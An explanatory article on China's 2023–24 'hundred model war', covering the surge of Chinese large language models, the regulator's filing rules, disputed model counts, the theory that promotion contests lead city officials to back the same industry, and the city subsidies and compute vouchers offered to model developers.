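# China's "hundred model war" and local-government subsidies for duplicate AI models

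## What the hundred model war was

The hundred model war (百模大战) was a surge of competing Chinese artificial intelligence projects in 2023 and 2024. It followed the American company OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Over the next eighteen months, Chinese internet companies, start-ups, universities and state laboratories announced well over a hundred large language models, the type of program behind ChatGPT. Many of the models did much the same thing. City governments offered money for building them, and Chinese developers and officials have since argued about whether the country needed so many.

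### Training a model and adapting one

A large language model, or "model" for short, is a program that continues text. Its makers train it on passages split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After enough of these adjustments, the model can summarise a report or answer a question, since both are ways of continuing a text. A chatbot usually needs a second, shorter round of training on sample answers and human ratings. *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?* (Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues, 2024) examined six Chinese models of this kind and found that their developers had relied heavily on web pages for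 training text.

Training a large model takes a great deal of text, engineers who can keep a long run from failing, and compute (processing power, mostly from specialised chips). *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* (Dong, 2023), a talk about the models of Tsinghua University in Beijing, listed training sets of between 400 billion and more than a trillion tokens. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which covers 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, has the best early figures on chips. Tsinghua's GLM-130B, with 130 billion parameters, used 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips for two months, or nearly 6,000 chip-days. The e-commerce group Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model on 128 such chips for 120 days but cut the run to 35. Ding and Xiao took this as evidence that a shortage of compute was already holding some Chinese models back. In October 2022, the United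 States restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

A foundation model is a general model, trained from scratch at this sort of cost, that others can adapt to particular uses. Adapting one is far cheaper, because the developer downloads the parameters of somebody else's finished model and trains it briefly on a smaller, specialised set of texts. When the start-up Baichuan published a model of 7 billion parameters on 15 June 2023, outside developers were discussing that same day how to adapt it on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to TMTPost's *中国大模型简史03*, a 2026 history of the period. A firm with less to spend can send its users' questions over the internet to a model running on its owner's computers and present the answers under the firm's own brand.

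Some cases fall in between. Many Chinese models build on Llama, an openly available model from the American company Meta, according to *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS. Building on Llama can mean lightly adapting the parameters Meta already trained, or copying Llama's design and training new parameters, which is much more expensive.

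### Who launched what, and when

Universities and public laboratories were the first to develop large models in China. Ding and Xiao date the country's first large pre-trained model to December 2020. Tsinghua University developed it with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit sponsored by the science ministry and the Beijing city authorities. Two other state-sponsored laboratories, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, worked with Alibaba and the search company Baidu on later models.

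ChatGPT prompted the other developers to join in. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released its more capable GPT-4, Tsinghua and the start-up Zhipu put online ChatGLM-6B, a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. Two days later, Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, using recordings instead of a live demonstration. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted on stage that Baidu was not completely ready and said it was going ahead because of market demand. TMTPost reports that Baidu's share price fell about 10% during the event.

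Well-known founders were starting companies in the same weeks. On 19 March, Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, announced the venture that became 01.AI. Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou, introduced Baichuan on 10 April with $50 million from himself and his friends. The image-recognition company SenseTime launched its models the same day, Alibaba showed Tongyi Qianwen on 11 April, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek followed on 6 May. High-Flyer, a quantitative investment fund, said on 11 April that it would enter the field, and by late May it had named its new company DeepSeek.

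A science ministry research centre surveyed the field that month and found developers in 14 provinces and regions, Gao (2023) reported in a Shanghai newspaper. Fudan University had a model called MOSS, and BAAI released Aquila in June. By July the entrants included education companies and financial institutions, according to TMTPost's *A Brief Competitive Landscape Analysis of Chinese AI Big Models* (2023), and more than 30 teams exhibited at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. That week the telecoms company Huawei launched a new version of its Pangu models for mines, railways and weather forecasting. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, did not launch its model until September.

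For most of this time the general public could not use the models. Companies offered them to business customers, or to individuals with an invitation code, while the government settled the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other central bodies issued interim measures on 10 July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), a summary of the final text, a provider must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing (备案) if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The measures do not apply to technology that a company or university does not offer to the public.

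Filing a model is more like applying for a licence than the English word "filing" suggests. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, describes the steps. The company collects a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model, and submits test accounts, a security report, its rules for labelling training data and its list of blocked keywords. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the office sends the file to the national regulator, which repeats the review and issues a number. A company that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a simpler registration, without the security report.

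The first approvals came at the end of August 2023. MERICS counts eight models in that batch, led by Ernie Bot. The regulator made no announcement, so The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* could report in September only that "a dozen or so" companies had apparently received permission. Developers then shifted their attention from launching models to finding customers, as Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) described in December. By mid-2024 they were cutting prices to attract customers. The filed services had more than 600 million registered users by August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024).

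### Where the phrase came from

Developers used the phrase "hundred model war" before the state did. One of its earliest appearances in print dates from March 2023, when an unnamed entrepreneur used it on OneMoreAI, a specialist podcast. According to Colville's *Hundred Model War*, the idea was that light regulation had let many companies enter the market, and ruthless competition would eliminate all but a few strong models.

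The name would also have reminded Chinese readers of the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战), which differs from it by a single character. In that 1940 campaign, Communist troops under Peng Dehuai attacked the invading Japanese army, and the Party later made a legend of it. The similarity gave a crowded product market a patriotic association, and state media took up the slogan enthusiastically.

The phrase spread quickly. In June 2023 a journalism dean at Beijing Normal University used it at a public event, and it appeared in news headlines. On 3 July Xinmin Evening News used it to head a page on the Shanghai conference, *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (2023). By September a senior Tencent executive was speaking of a "war of a hundred models", in a Reuters story that BusinessWorld carried. In December the phrase entered the official review of the year's language. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2023) lists it among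 the top ten new words, translated as "hundred-models campaign", and not among the top ten buzzwords, where Colville places it. The buzzword list, a companion to the new words list, has "Large Language Models" instead, as printed in China Daily.

In November 2023, Robin Li said that China had too many models and too few applications, the South China Morning Post reported. In July 2024 he attacked the hundred model war by name. Officials kept using the term. An official report on China's digital development, *国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* (2024), described AI as moving from a hundred model war in research to a hundred flowers blooming in applications.

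### How many models there were

The published totals disagree because they measure different things. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives a figure for lighter registrations, which accompanies the last kind of total in the table, filed services.

| Date | Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 79 | Announced models with more than 1 billion parameters | Gao |
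| July 2023 | About 130 | Models launched since 2019 by companies, universities and institutes | Caixin |
| September 2023 | At least 130 | Large language models, leaving out dozens of industry-specific versions | BusinessWorld |
| October 2023 | 238 | Models launched, on no stated definition | South China Morning Post |
| March 2024 | 117 | Filed services | Wen-Yi and colleagues |
| July 2024 | Over 300 | Large language models of any quality | Colville |
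| August 2024 | Over 190 | Filed services | Xinhua |
| December 2024 | 302 | Filed services, with 105 registered applications on top | Digital Policy Alert |

No row gives an accurate count of foundation models. The September figure, from the brokerage CLSA, probably comes closest because it excludes industry versions that link to a company's core model. Counts of announced models can include research models that nobody outside the laboratory ever used. Filing counts omit models for internal or research use, however large, and include adapted models, since the rules require only that a provider use a foundation model from a lawful source. Colville also cites a March 2024 estimate by government statisticians that about 100 of China's models were substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT.

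Many of the models in the early totals predate the war. *法媒:人工智能大模型,中国3年发布79个* (塔兹鲁特), a translated French article, breaks down the 79 models by year: 2 in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first five months of 2023. The consultancy CCID, whose count Caixin used, counted about 130 launches, 64 of them in the first seven months of 2023. By either count, China had some 60 models before 2023, so the subsidies that cities announced that year cannot have produced them.

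The jump from 130 models in September to 238 in October seems to reflect a change of definition more than a month of new releases. Robin Li gave the October figure and compared it with 79 in June, which matches the ministry centre's survey of models with at least 1 billion parameters. If he was mixing two definitions, the threefold rise he described over four months overstates the growth. World totals vary even more. CLSA gave China 40% of all large language models and the United States 50%, which implies about 325 worldwide. China Daily's *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024) cites a white paper on the digital economy that, less than a year later, counted 1,328 worldwide and gave China 36%, or nearly 480. China's share is similar in both counts, though the second includes about four times as many models.

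Few of the models announced in 2023 reached the public that year. Of the 302 services filed by the end of 2024, 238 were filed in 2024, so only 64 had completed the process by the end of 2023. The 238 matches Li's number by coincidence.

About half of the activity was in Beijing. According to Gao's report, 38 of the 79 models were there. Jiang's *Beijing now home to half of China-developed AI models* reports that a city official later claimed 40 of about 80. Finet reported that in November 2023 the city counted 122 development teams, also about half the national total, though this figure counts teams rather than models.

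### Which governments could pay

China's levels of government run from the central government down to provinces, then cities, then urban districts and rural counties. Beijing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of a province. Each level answers to the one above it but has its own budget, officials and plans for industry. Local governments do most of the country's public spending.

The central government sets the goals. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for Chinese AI to match the world's best by 2020 and make breakthroughs by 2025. Central bodies also pay for research, traditionally through grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, and run national investment funds. Provinces can finance their own investment funds and laboratories, as Zhejiang did with Zhejiang Lab. Cities deal with companies more directly. They can give grants, cover part of a developer's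 computing bill, buy stakes through city-owned funds, and supply land or a data centre. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), which four other city bodies co-signed, promised special awards to developers with major results. Districts, which run many of the business parks, can add cheap offices and their own cash.

Local governments usually tie such programmes to a national one. The *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)*, translated by CSET, gives the national "AI+" strategy as the city agencies' reason for acting. Other cities could act on the same strategy, and a developer that one city turned down could apply to another.

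That arrangement raises the question of duplication, in which several developers or governments pay separately for things that do nearly the same job. Some duplication would have happened anyway, since technology companies worldwide had seen from ChatGPT what was possible. It is harder to establish how much the Chinese state added and whether the money was wasted.

The hundred model war might also settle whether rivalry between city officials can start an AI race when no owner is asking for one. Racing means moving faster, or taking fewer precautions, than one would choose if rivals were not moving too. A listed company may race because its shareholders demand it. Some Chinese developers described a different pressure. Colville quotes one entrepreneur who said in July 2024 that, with AI being discussed at every industry summit, a firm that stayed out would look "not very active". City officials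 have no shareholders, but they compete with one another for promotion.

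## How competition for promotion can lead officials to back the same industry

Economists describe Chinese local officials as competing in a "promotion tournament", in which superiors decide whom to promote by comparing officials' performance, above all in economic growth. Scholars developed this theory long before ChatGPT to explain China's rapid growth, and they still disagree about how much it explains. If the theory is right, ambitious mayors may back the same industry as everyone else even if they know the country has little use for another such project.

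### How the tournament works

The Communist Party's Organization Department manages the appointment, evaluation, promotion and demotion of officials, from provincial governors down to township chiefs, as Luo, Wang and Yang explain in *Laboratories of Autocracy* (2025). The level below the provinces has 333 prefectures, most of them cities. A party secretary and a mayor lead each prefecture, and the secretary has more power.

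Superiors must judge which of these leaders are good at the job. A city's growth rate alone is a poor guide, since the growth may come from a port or a national boom. Comparing leaders of similar cities removes some of the effect of luck.

City leaders compete for promotion mostly with others in the same province. Luo and Qin (2021), in *China's Local Political Turnover in the Twenty-First Century*, followed city leaders from 2000 to 2018 and found that 98% of party secretaries and 92% of mayors stayed in the province when they changed jobs. There are few posts above them, so when one leader is promoted, another is usually passed over. Leaders are judged against their rivals, so a mayor whose city grows by 8% looks good if neighbouring cities grow by 6% and bad if they grow by 10%.

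Leaders also have little time to impress their superiors, which gives them a reason to prefer projects that will be noticed quickly. In 70% to 80% of Luo and Qin's observations, the leader had held the post for four years or less.

### Two mayors and one fashionable industry

Suppose two mayors in the same province each have money for one project. Each can back AI or a local speciality, say ceramics in one city and ship parts in the other. The first AI project is worth 6 to the country, but a second adds only 1 because it does much the same job. Each speciality is worth 4.

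The mayors' superiors score any AI project 6, whether it is the first or the second, and any speciality 4. They promote the mayor with the higher score and draw lots if the scores are equal.

| Choices | Scores | Who wins promotion | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both back AI | 6 and 6 | Either, by lot | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| One backs AI, one a speciality | 6 and 4 | The mayor who backed AI | 6 + 4 = 10 |
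| Both back specialities | 4 and 4 | Either, by lot | 4 + 4 = 8 |

If the second mayor backs AI, the first has an even chance of promotion with AI and no chance with ceramics. If the second backs ship parts, the first is certain of promotion with AI and has an even chance with ceramics. AI is therefore the better choice either way. The same is true for the second mayor, so both back AI and the country gets 7 instead of 10. Each mayor would have had the same even chance of promotion if both had backed their specialities, and the country would have got 8.

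Even with better scoring, both mayors would still choose AI. Suppose their superiors scored two AI projects at their true joint value, or 3.5 each. A mayor who switched to ceramics would then score 4, but the rival would have the only AI project, score 6 and win the promotion.

To end the duplication, the superiors would also have to stop rewarding rank, for instance by giving each mayor a bonus in proportion to the score. One mayor would then back the speciality for a score of 4 rather than AI for 3.5. The bonus would work only with the better scoring, because a mayor who could always get 6 for AI would never choose the speciality for 4.

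The example makes the strong assumptions that the mayors care only about promotion, that their superiors reward the choice of industry regardless of the outcome, and that neither mayor minds copying a rival. Researchers have tested similar ideas, but in studies of growth and industrial policy in general.

### Whether growth wins promotion

Li and Zhou (2005) provided the founding evidence for this theory in *Political turnover and economic performance*. They studied the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's term mattered more than growth in a single year. Zhou Li-An developed the theory further in a 2007 Chinese-language article, and the theory became one of the most cited ideas in the study of Chinese politics.

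Other researchers have had trouble finding the same link. In 2012, Su and others reported that Li and Zhou's result could reverse once they corrected coding errors in some key variables. The same year, Shih, Adolph and Liu found that growth did not significantly help a member's rank in the Party's Central Committee. They put more weight on factional ties, meaning personal connections to senior leaders.

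In a 2018 study, Landry, Lü and Duan compared three levels of government and found that economic growth improved the chances of promotion only for county leaders, the lowest of the three. Michael Wiebe reached the same conclusion in 2020 after repeating several published tests, including one on provincial leaders in the period Li and Zhou studied. He had to assemble his own data, so his work does not strictly replicate theirs.

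| Study | Officials | Years | Significant link between growth and promotion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Provincial leaders | 1979–1995 | Yes |
| Shih, Adolph and Liu | Central Committee members | 1982–2002 | No |
| Landry, Lü and Duan | Provincial, city and county leaders | 1999–2007 | Only in counties |
| Wiebe | Provincial, city and county leaders | 1979–1995, 1999–2012 and 1999–2007 respectively | Only in counties |
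| Luo and Qin | City party secretaries and mayors | 2000–2018 | Yes for secretaries, not clearly for mayors |

*Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (Pang, Keng and Zhang, 2023) lists ten selected studies of the link between performance and promotion. Three found a significant link, five did not, and two found one only among county leaders. The leaders' rank may explain part of the disagreement. Pang and colleagues think performance matters more for junior leaders, who have yet to prove themselves, while the Party also weighs factional loyalty when it fills provincial posts.

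The officials who subsidised AI models mostly worked in cities, between those two levels. Luo and Qin found that a city's party secretary was more likely to be promoted after a year of fast growth, but less likely when nearby cities in the same province grew faster. Growth in nearby cities across the provincial border made no significant difference, which fits the idea that superiors compare a secretary with direct rivals. Mayors are different because many move up to be party secretary of the same city, which depends on when the secretary leaves.

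The link between growth and promotion is weak even where it exists. Luo and Qin estimate that, for secretaries and mayors together, ten extra percentage points of growth in a year, enough to double the average city's growth rate, were associated with an increase of about one percentage point in the chance of promotion. A postgraduate degree was associated with an increase of 2.5 percentage points.

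Pang and colleagues argue that most of this research addresses the wrong question, because even if growth wins promotions, officials may not respond by working harder for growth. They can also get ahead through personal ties, displays of loyalty or bribes. Local leaders the researchers interviewed agreed that performance helps, but some hinted that it was rarely their main concern.

They therefore tested behaviour directly, using data on city party secretaries from 2000 to 2015. They measured effort by the share of the city budget spent on infrastructure and, for later years, by the city's borrowing through its financing companies. Secretaries with many rivals for each vacancy did not spend or borrow significantly more than those with few. There was also no significant difference between secretaries close to the cut-off for promotion and those well ahead of it or far behind.

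This is a serious problem for the claim that the tournament explains China's growth, but less of one for the two-mayor example. The example is about which industry a city backs, and spending and borrowing measure only how hard the city pushes for growth. A secretary could move money from ceramics to AI without changing the total budget.

### From growth to compliance

Growth has probably counted for less in promotions since 2013, the year after Xi Jinping took power. Late that year, the Organization Department barred superiors from choosing officials simply on local GDP and its growth rate, and told them to pay more attention to local debt. Luo and Qin found a significant link between growth and secretaries' promotion before 2013 but not afterwards. They confirmed the difference between the two periods in one test but not in another. Luo and colleagues, using data to 2020, still found a positive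 but weaker link in recent years.

However, superiors can rank officials on other things. Luo and colleagues scored city leaders on innovation and compliance. Leaders scored highly for innovation if they were among the first to adopt local policies that later spread widely, and highly for compliance if they were quick to adopt central government policies. Before 2013, a leader one standard deviation above average on innovation was 8.2% more likely to be promoted, while compliance made no difference. After 2013, innovation no longer helped, and a leader one standard deviation above average on compliance was 7.8% more likely to be promoted. Both results hold after controlling for local growth.

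The two-mayor example fits this later contest better than it fits the original one. The superiors in the example may give AI a score of 6 because the central government has called for it, even if they do not believe it will raise a city's GDP.

### Following the central government

In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, the largest study of which industries Chinese governments choose, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used large language models to identify industrial policies among 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. They counted a document only if it contained specific measures to favour or restrain particular industries and change the economy's long-run structure. About 770,000 documents qualified. Provincial governments issued 45% of them, cities 38%, the central government 13%, and districts, counties and townships the rest.

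Subsidies appear in 48% of cities' policies, compared with 25% of the central government's, which rely more on regulation. The average city targets only about 7% of industries in a year, so a city that backs AI is passing over most other industries.

Cities tend to back the industries that higher levels of government have chosen. Fang and colleagues' estimates imply that a city was about 40% more likely to back an industry in a year when its province did, and about 25% more likely when the central government did. The central government's influence on cities was mostly insignificant before 2013 and became significant afterwards.

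Fang and colleagues measure competition for promotion by the number of cities in a province, reasoning that more cities mean more leaders competing for the attention of the same superiors. Cities with more competitors followed the central government more closely. Doubling the number of cities in a province was associated with a further rise of about 12% in the likelihood that a city backed an industry the central government favoured. They write that competition also makes cities follow their province more closely, but their estimate of this effect is small and not statistically significant.

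Party secretaries who shared a hometown, college or former workplace with the province's leaders followed their superiors less closely, perhaps because well-connected officials have less need to prove their loyalty. Such ties made no significant difference for mayors.

These results weakly support the tournament explanation. Large and small provinces differ in many ways besides the competition for posts, and Fang and colleagues call their findings descriptive because they did not isolate causes.

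The researchers also found that cities in the same province have grown more alike in the industries they back, and offer three explanations: instructions from above, competition for the same firms, and learning from cities that have done well. Only the second involves rivalry between cities, and cities may want those firms for the tax revenue as much as for their leaders' careers.

Some duplication could also spread without any rivalry between officials. After a leader transferred from one city to another of the same rank, the new city became more likely to back the industries the old one had backed.

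### How imitators fare

In the two-mayor example, the second AI project adds little because the first already does the same job. To study real latecomers, Fang and colleagues ranked about 330 cities in each industry by when they first backed it. Official support was associated with about 15% more new business capital in the industry in the earliest cities, but only about 2% more in the last ones. Late cities attracted nearly as many extra firms as early ones, but the firms brought less capital.

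Revenue and profit followed a similar pattern. When Fang and colleagues compared each firm with itself over time, firms in the earliest cities gained slightly from official support. In a linear estimate, the association with support turns negative after about the first 27 cities for revenue and about the first 70 for profit. In the last cities to join, support was associated with roughly 10% lower revenue and 6% lower profit. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a Stanford University summary of the research, also lists lower productivity among the drawbacks of imitation, but the paper's estimates for imitators do not cover productivity.

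Overcrowding would explain this pattern, and it fits the example most closely. But imitators also seem to choose badly. Late adopters were less likely to pick industries in which they already had an advantage. They relied on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land, and used research support less because it is harder to run. A poorly managed city might have done badly even in an industry that no other city backed.

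Across early and late cities together, firms in favoured industries received about 6% more in subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have long-term loans. Official support also attracted new firms, and subsidies and cheap land were among the most effective tools.

The effect on productivity was positive but brief. Support for research was associated with the largest gains, while some of the measures meant to attract new firms were linked to lower productivity. Subsidies were associated with higher productivity, but Fang and colleagues calculated productivity from revenue, which a subsidy can raise without making a firm more efficient.

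### Rivals who would rather not copy

Rivalry can also discourage imitation. Luo and colleagues identified 115,679 policies of all kinds that city governments carried out between 2004 and 2020, and traced where each one began. Local governments originated 82% of them. Officials seem to have promoted their own policies for the credit. After the leader of the city where a policy began left office, the policy spread about 42% more slowly.

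If officials get credit for inventing policies that other cities adopt, their rivals have a reason not to adopt them. Luo and colleagues found that cities with similar incomes tended to have similar policies, as one would expect if they were learning from each other. But policies were slightly less similar where the cities' leaders resembled each other in age, education and career, and so were probably competing for the same posts. Each standard deviation of extra similarity between leaders was associated with only 0.2% less similarity between policies. The difference remained when the researchers followed the same pair of cities through changes of leader. They cite Beijing's refusal to adopt Shanghai's widely praised auctions of car licence plates as an example of such rivalry.

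This seems to contradict the two-mayor example, in which rivals make the same choice. The explanation is probably that a mayor makes a neighbouring rival look good by copying the rival's invention, but not by adopting a central policy.

Luo and colleagues make this argument themselves and find that officials became less reluctant to copy rivals after 2013. Central policies made up about 30% of a typical city's programme before then and rose to 42% by 2020. AI had been a central priority since the State Council's 2017 plan, so a mayor could announce support for AI models in 2023 without promoting a competitor's idea.

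As the central government gained more influence over which industries cities backed, those industries suited the cities less well. Luo and colleagues measured how well an industry suited a city by whether the city already had the industry's suppliers, and by how much private investors had put into it before the government stepped in. Industries that the central government promoted were 18% to 22% less suited to the cities that backed them than industries that local governments had chosen on their own. Wind power, for example, began in the windy north-west, but after 2013 central directives pushed it into Hunan and Hubei, where the wind is weak and some wind farms ended up as "ghost" projects. Data centres raise the same problem, since they cost more to run in places without cool weather and reliable electricity.

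Luo and colleagues estimate that this poorer fit costs China 580 billion yuan a year in industrial output. Centralisation also makes officials less reluctant to adopt good policies from their rivals, but they estimate that benefit at only 121 billion yuan. The calculation is rough and covers only how well policies suit local conditions. It leaves out national security, which could be an important omission for AI. Luo and colleagues find that the central government is more likely than local governments to promote industries that matter for security.

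### Other reasons to back AI

Almost all of this evidence predates the hundred model war. Fang and colleagues' documents end in 2022, and the other data end between 1995 and 2020. Using this evidence to explain why cities subsidised AI models in 2023 is therefore an inference. Officials also had other reasons to want an AI industry.

Local governments also compete for firms because they bring taxes and jobs, and Fang and colleagues think this is why cities try to capture whole supply chains. About 15% of the cities' industrial policies list employment as an aim, compared with 10% of the central government's. A model developer usually employs far fewer people than a factory, so officials who hoped for new jobs were probably counting more on the businesses that might gather around it.

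Cities also had good reason to look for new taxpayers. For years they had raised much of their money by selling land-use rights, and those sales fell sharply in the property slump that began in 2021. The studies of promotion and industrial policy do not measure how far the lost income pushed officials towards AI.

Officials may also repeat a central slogan to show loyalty, whether or not any rival is doing the same. Luo and colleagues found that local policy documents became about twice as similar to the central ones after 2013, even with the slogans left out of the comparison. A city could show obedience by publishing an AI plan without funding it, but officials apparently spent money on some of these choices too. When Luo and colleagues looked only at industrial policies that promised firms money, the centrally promoted industries suited their cities just as poorly.

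These motives are hard to separate from competition for promotion, because tax revenue, jobs and obedience can all help an official's career. But an official who wants tax revenue should lose interest in AI once other cities have attracted the best firms, while one who wants promotion may back it anyway, as in the two-mayor example, where only a mayor who stays out is sure to lose.

A direct test would compare how soon cities adopted AI measures after ChatGPT's release. If competition for promotion mattered, cities with many rivals in their province should have acted sooner than others with similar finances and technical strengths. So should cities whose party secretaries lacked personal ties to the province's leaders.

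## City subsidies and compute vouchers for model developers

Seventy-five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Beijing's city government promised to support a Chinese rival. Shanghai and Shenzhen had their own policies by the end of May 2023, and by March 2024 at least 17 cities had promised to pay part of AI companies' computing bills. Most of these subsidies could help a start-up adapt a model or train a small one, but few came near the cost of training a leading foundation model.

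### Three cities in 2023

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology promised in a white paper on 13 February 2023 to help leading companies build a model comparable to ChatGPT, TechNode reported. Baidu presented Ernie Bot a month later. The city already had 1,048 core AI companies, 29% of the national total, according to 中国日报网's *北京:支持头部企业打造对标ChatGPT的大模型* (2023). Neither report mentions a sum of money.

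In late April the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to general AI for the first time, according to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The Beijing Municipal Government followed in May with detailed plans, issuing both 21 measures to promote general AI and the *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), dated 30 May.

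The Beijing Municipal Government's 21 measures begin with compute. The city planned to recruit cloud companies to a "computing power partnership", build two public computing centres, manage chips from several clouds on one platform, and draw on compute in neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Heide named Alibaba's cloud company and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center as the partners, and expected model developers in the city to get priority. Other measures covered training data, tests for models, and the use of AI in government, medicine and finance.

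The plan's numerical targets were for the size of the industry. According to the city's drafting note, Beijing wanted its core AI industry to reach 300 billion yuan by 2025, growing by at least 10% a year, and related industries to exceed 1 trillion yuan. Superiors can use figures like these to compare city leaders.

On 11 July the bureau announced a first batch of subsidies, worth over 40 million yuan ($5.6 million), for companies training large language models (Cheng, 2023, *Game-changer AI gets full support*). By then, ten organisations had also opened 18 data sets, totalling nearly 500 terabytes, for companies to train on.

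Shanghai offered support through several policies. On 17 May it promised AI coupons to small companies that rented local AI computing facilities, according to Miao's *Shanghai Takes New Steps to Support SMEs* (2023). Within weeks, a policy on private investment let private companies use technology vouchers to rent compute and encouraged government departments to rent from privately financed facilities, according to Economic Daily's *人工智能产业布局提速* (2023). The city also extended an interest subsidy of up to 1.5 percentage points for AI projects to the end of 2027, according to Jin's *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* (2023). Another policy offered less than 30% of a project's cost, up to 20 million yuan, for work on chips, core algorithms and basic software, according to the South China Morning Post.

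Shanghai did not publish a policy devoted to large models until 20 October. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and its partner agencies offered to refund developers up to 10% of the cost of rented compute, depending on the size of the chip cluster and on results. State-owned companies and public institutions were to open their work to large models and favour models that had passed a city evaluation. The policy has no target for the size of the industry.

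Shenzhen relied more on investment. Economic Daily reported that the city's action plan of 31 May 2023 called for a group of AI funds totalling 100 billion yuan and a first list of city tasks on which companies could try out AI. The 100 billion yuan was a target for investment capital rather than a budget for grants, so it is not comparable to Beijing's first batch. A government guidance fund buys stakes in companies and usually raises much of its money from outside investors.

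### How much the cities copied

Beijing and Shenzhen released their plans a day apart, too close together for either city to have copied the other's finished text. Both were probably responding to the central government. The Politburo had issued its statement in April, and the leadership's annual economic conference in December 2022 had called for faster AI research and use.

Shanghai's October policy seems to borrow more from earlier policies. Like Beijing five months before, Shanghai planned to pool compute on a city platform, share training text, build a centre for testing models and adapt software to Chinese chips. Both cities also promised, in similar words, a "regular" service to guide developers through security assessments and algorithm filing. Some overlap was unavoidable, since every developer needed chips and data and had to follow the same national filing rules. The cities differed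 more in how they paid. Beijing arranged access through partners, Shanghai refunded rent and Shenzhen planned funds.

Other cities began offering support that summer. In August, two public computing centres in Wuhan offered local companies, universities and institutes free or supported use of Huawei and Nvidia chips to build general and industry models (China Daily, *Wuhan issues large AI model incentive plan*, 2023).

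In public, officials talked about competing with the United States, not with other Chinese cities. Yu Linwei, deputy head of Shanghai's Xuhui district, told the World AI Conference in July 2023 that China needed its own general model within months. Without one, he warned, the country "might not even be able to see the 'taillights of cars'" ahead, Cheng reported. Yu's district also had a local interest, since Shanghai's October policy named it as a place for model developers to gather. His speech is consistent with either a desire for promotion or a fear of American dominance.

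Some experts were already worried about duplication. Zhao Zhiyun, head of the science ministry's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, told Economic Daily in June that each region should build on its own strengths and avoid wasteful repeat projects. Dai Qionghai of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, by contrast, thought the government needed to spend more if China was to reach the front rank, Cheng reported.

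### What one Shenzhen district offered

Qianhai, a business district of Shenzhen, published one of the most detailed offers in January 2024. CSET translated it and presents it as an example of how local governments compete for AI companies. The table lists the main payments in the Shenzhen Qianhai Management Bureau's *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone* (2024).

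| Purpose | Payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Office rent for new AI companies | 60 yuan per square metre a month for three years | 3 million yuan a year |
| Revenue growth | 0.1% of the annual increase | 5 million yuan |
| AI data centre or scheduling platform costing at least 100 million yuan | 5% of the previous year's investment | 20 million yuan in total |
| Release of an industry model with more than ten commercial uses | One-off reward | 1 million yuan |
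| Demonstration of AI in use | 10% of investment | 2 million yuan, for ten projects a year |
| AI innovation centre run by a major company or a national-level platform | 10% of hardware and software costs | 5 million yuan |
| Research on a problem chosen by the district | Up to 20% of research costs | 5 million yuan per project |
| Data brokerage | 1% of income | 200,000 yuan |
| Self-driving vehicles in commercial service | 200,000 yuan per vehicle | 10 million yuan per company |
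| New electric air-taxi route | 1 million yuan, or 2 million across the border | None given |
| AI industry events | 20% of costs | 1 million yuan |

Eligible companies could also pay corporate income tax at 15%, and the district would refund any income tax above 15% paid by their foreign staff who were senior or had scarce skills. No company could receive more than 30 million yuan a year under the measures, or claim for the same thing from both Qianhai and a neighbouring district.

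The district paid companies more for renting offices there than for releasing models. An AI company with an office of about 4,200 square metres could collect the full rent subsidy of 9 million yuan over three years, nine times the reward for releasing an industry model. The reward for growth was modest by comparison, since a company would have to add 5 billion yuan in annual revenue to earn the maximum.

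The model reward encouraged duplication because any number of companies could claim it for similar models. But a company first had to find more than ten commercial uses for its model, so one released only to please officials would not have qualified. Another version of the measures, an undated one from the same bureau (前海管理局), rewards research spending instead of revenue growth and requires the bureau's agreement before a data centre can receive support.

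The 2024 measures include no help with the cost of renting compute. Shenzhen offered that at city level.

### How a compute voucher works

A compute voucher (算力券) is a local-government credit or refund that covers part of a company's bill for rented compute. The company often pays the whole bill first and is refunded later. The procedure is clearest in *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), a guide from the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone in the city's south-east.

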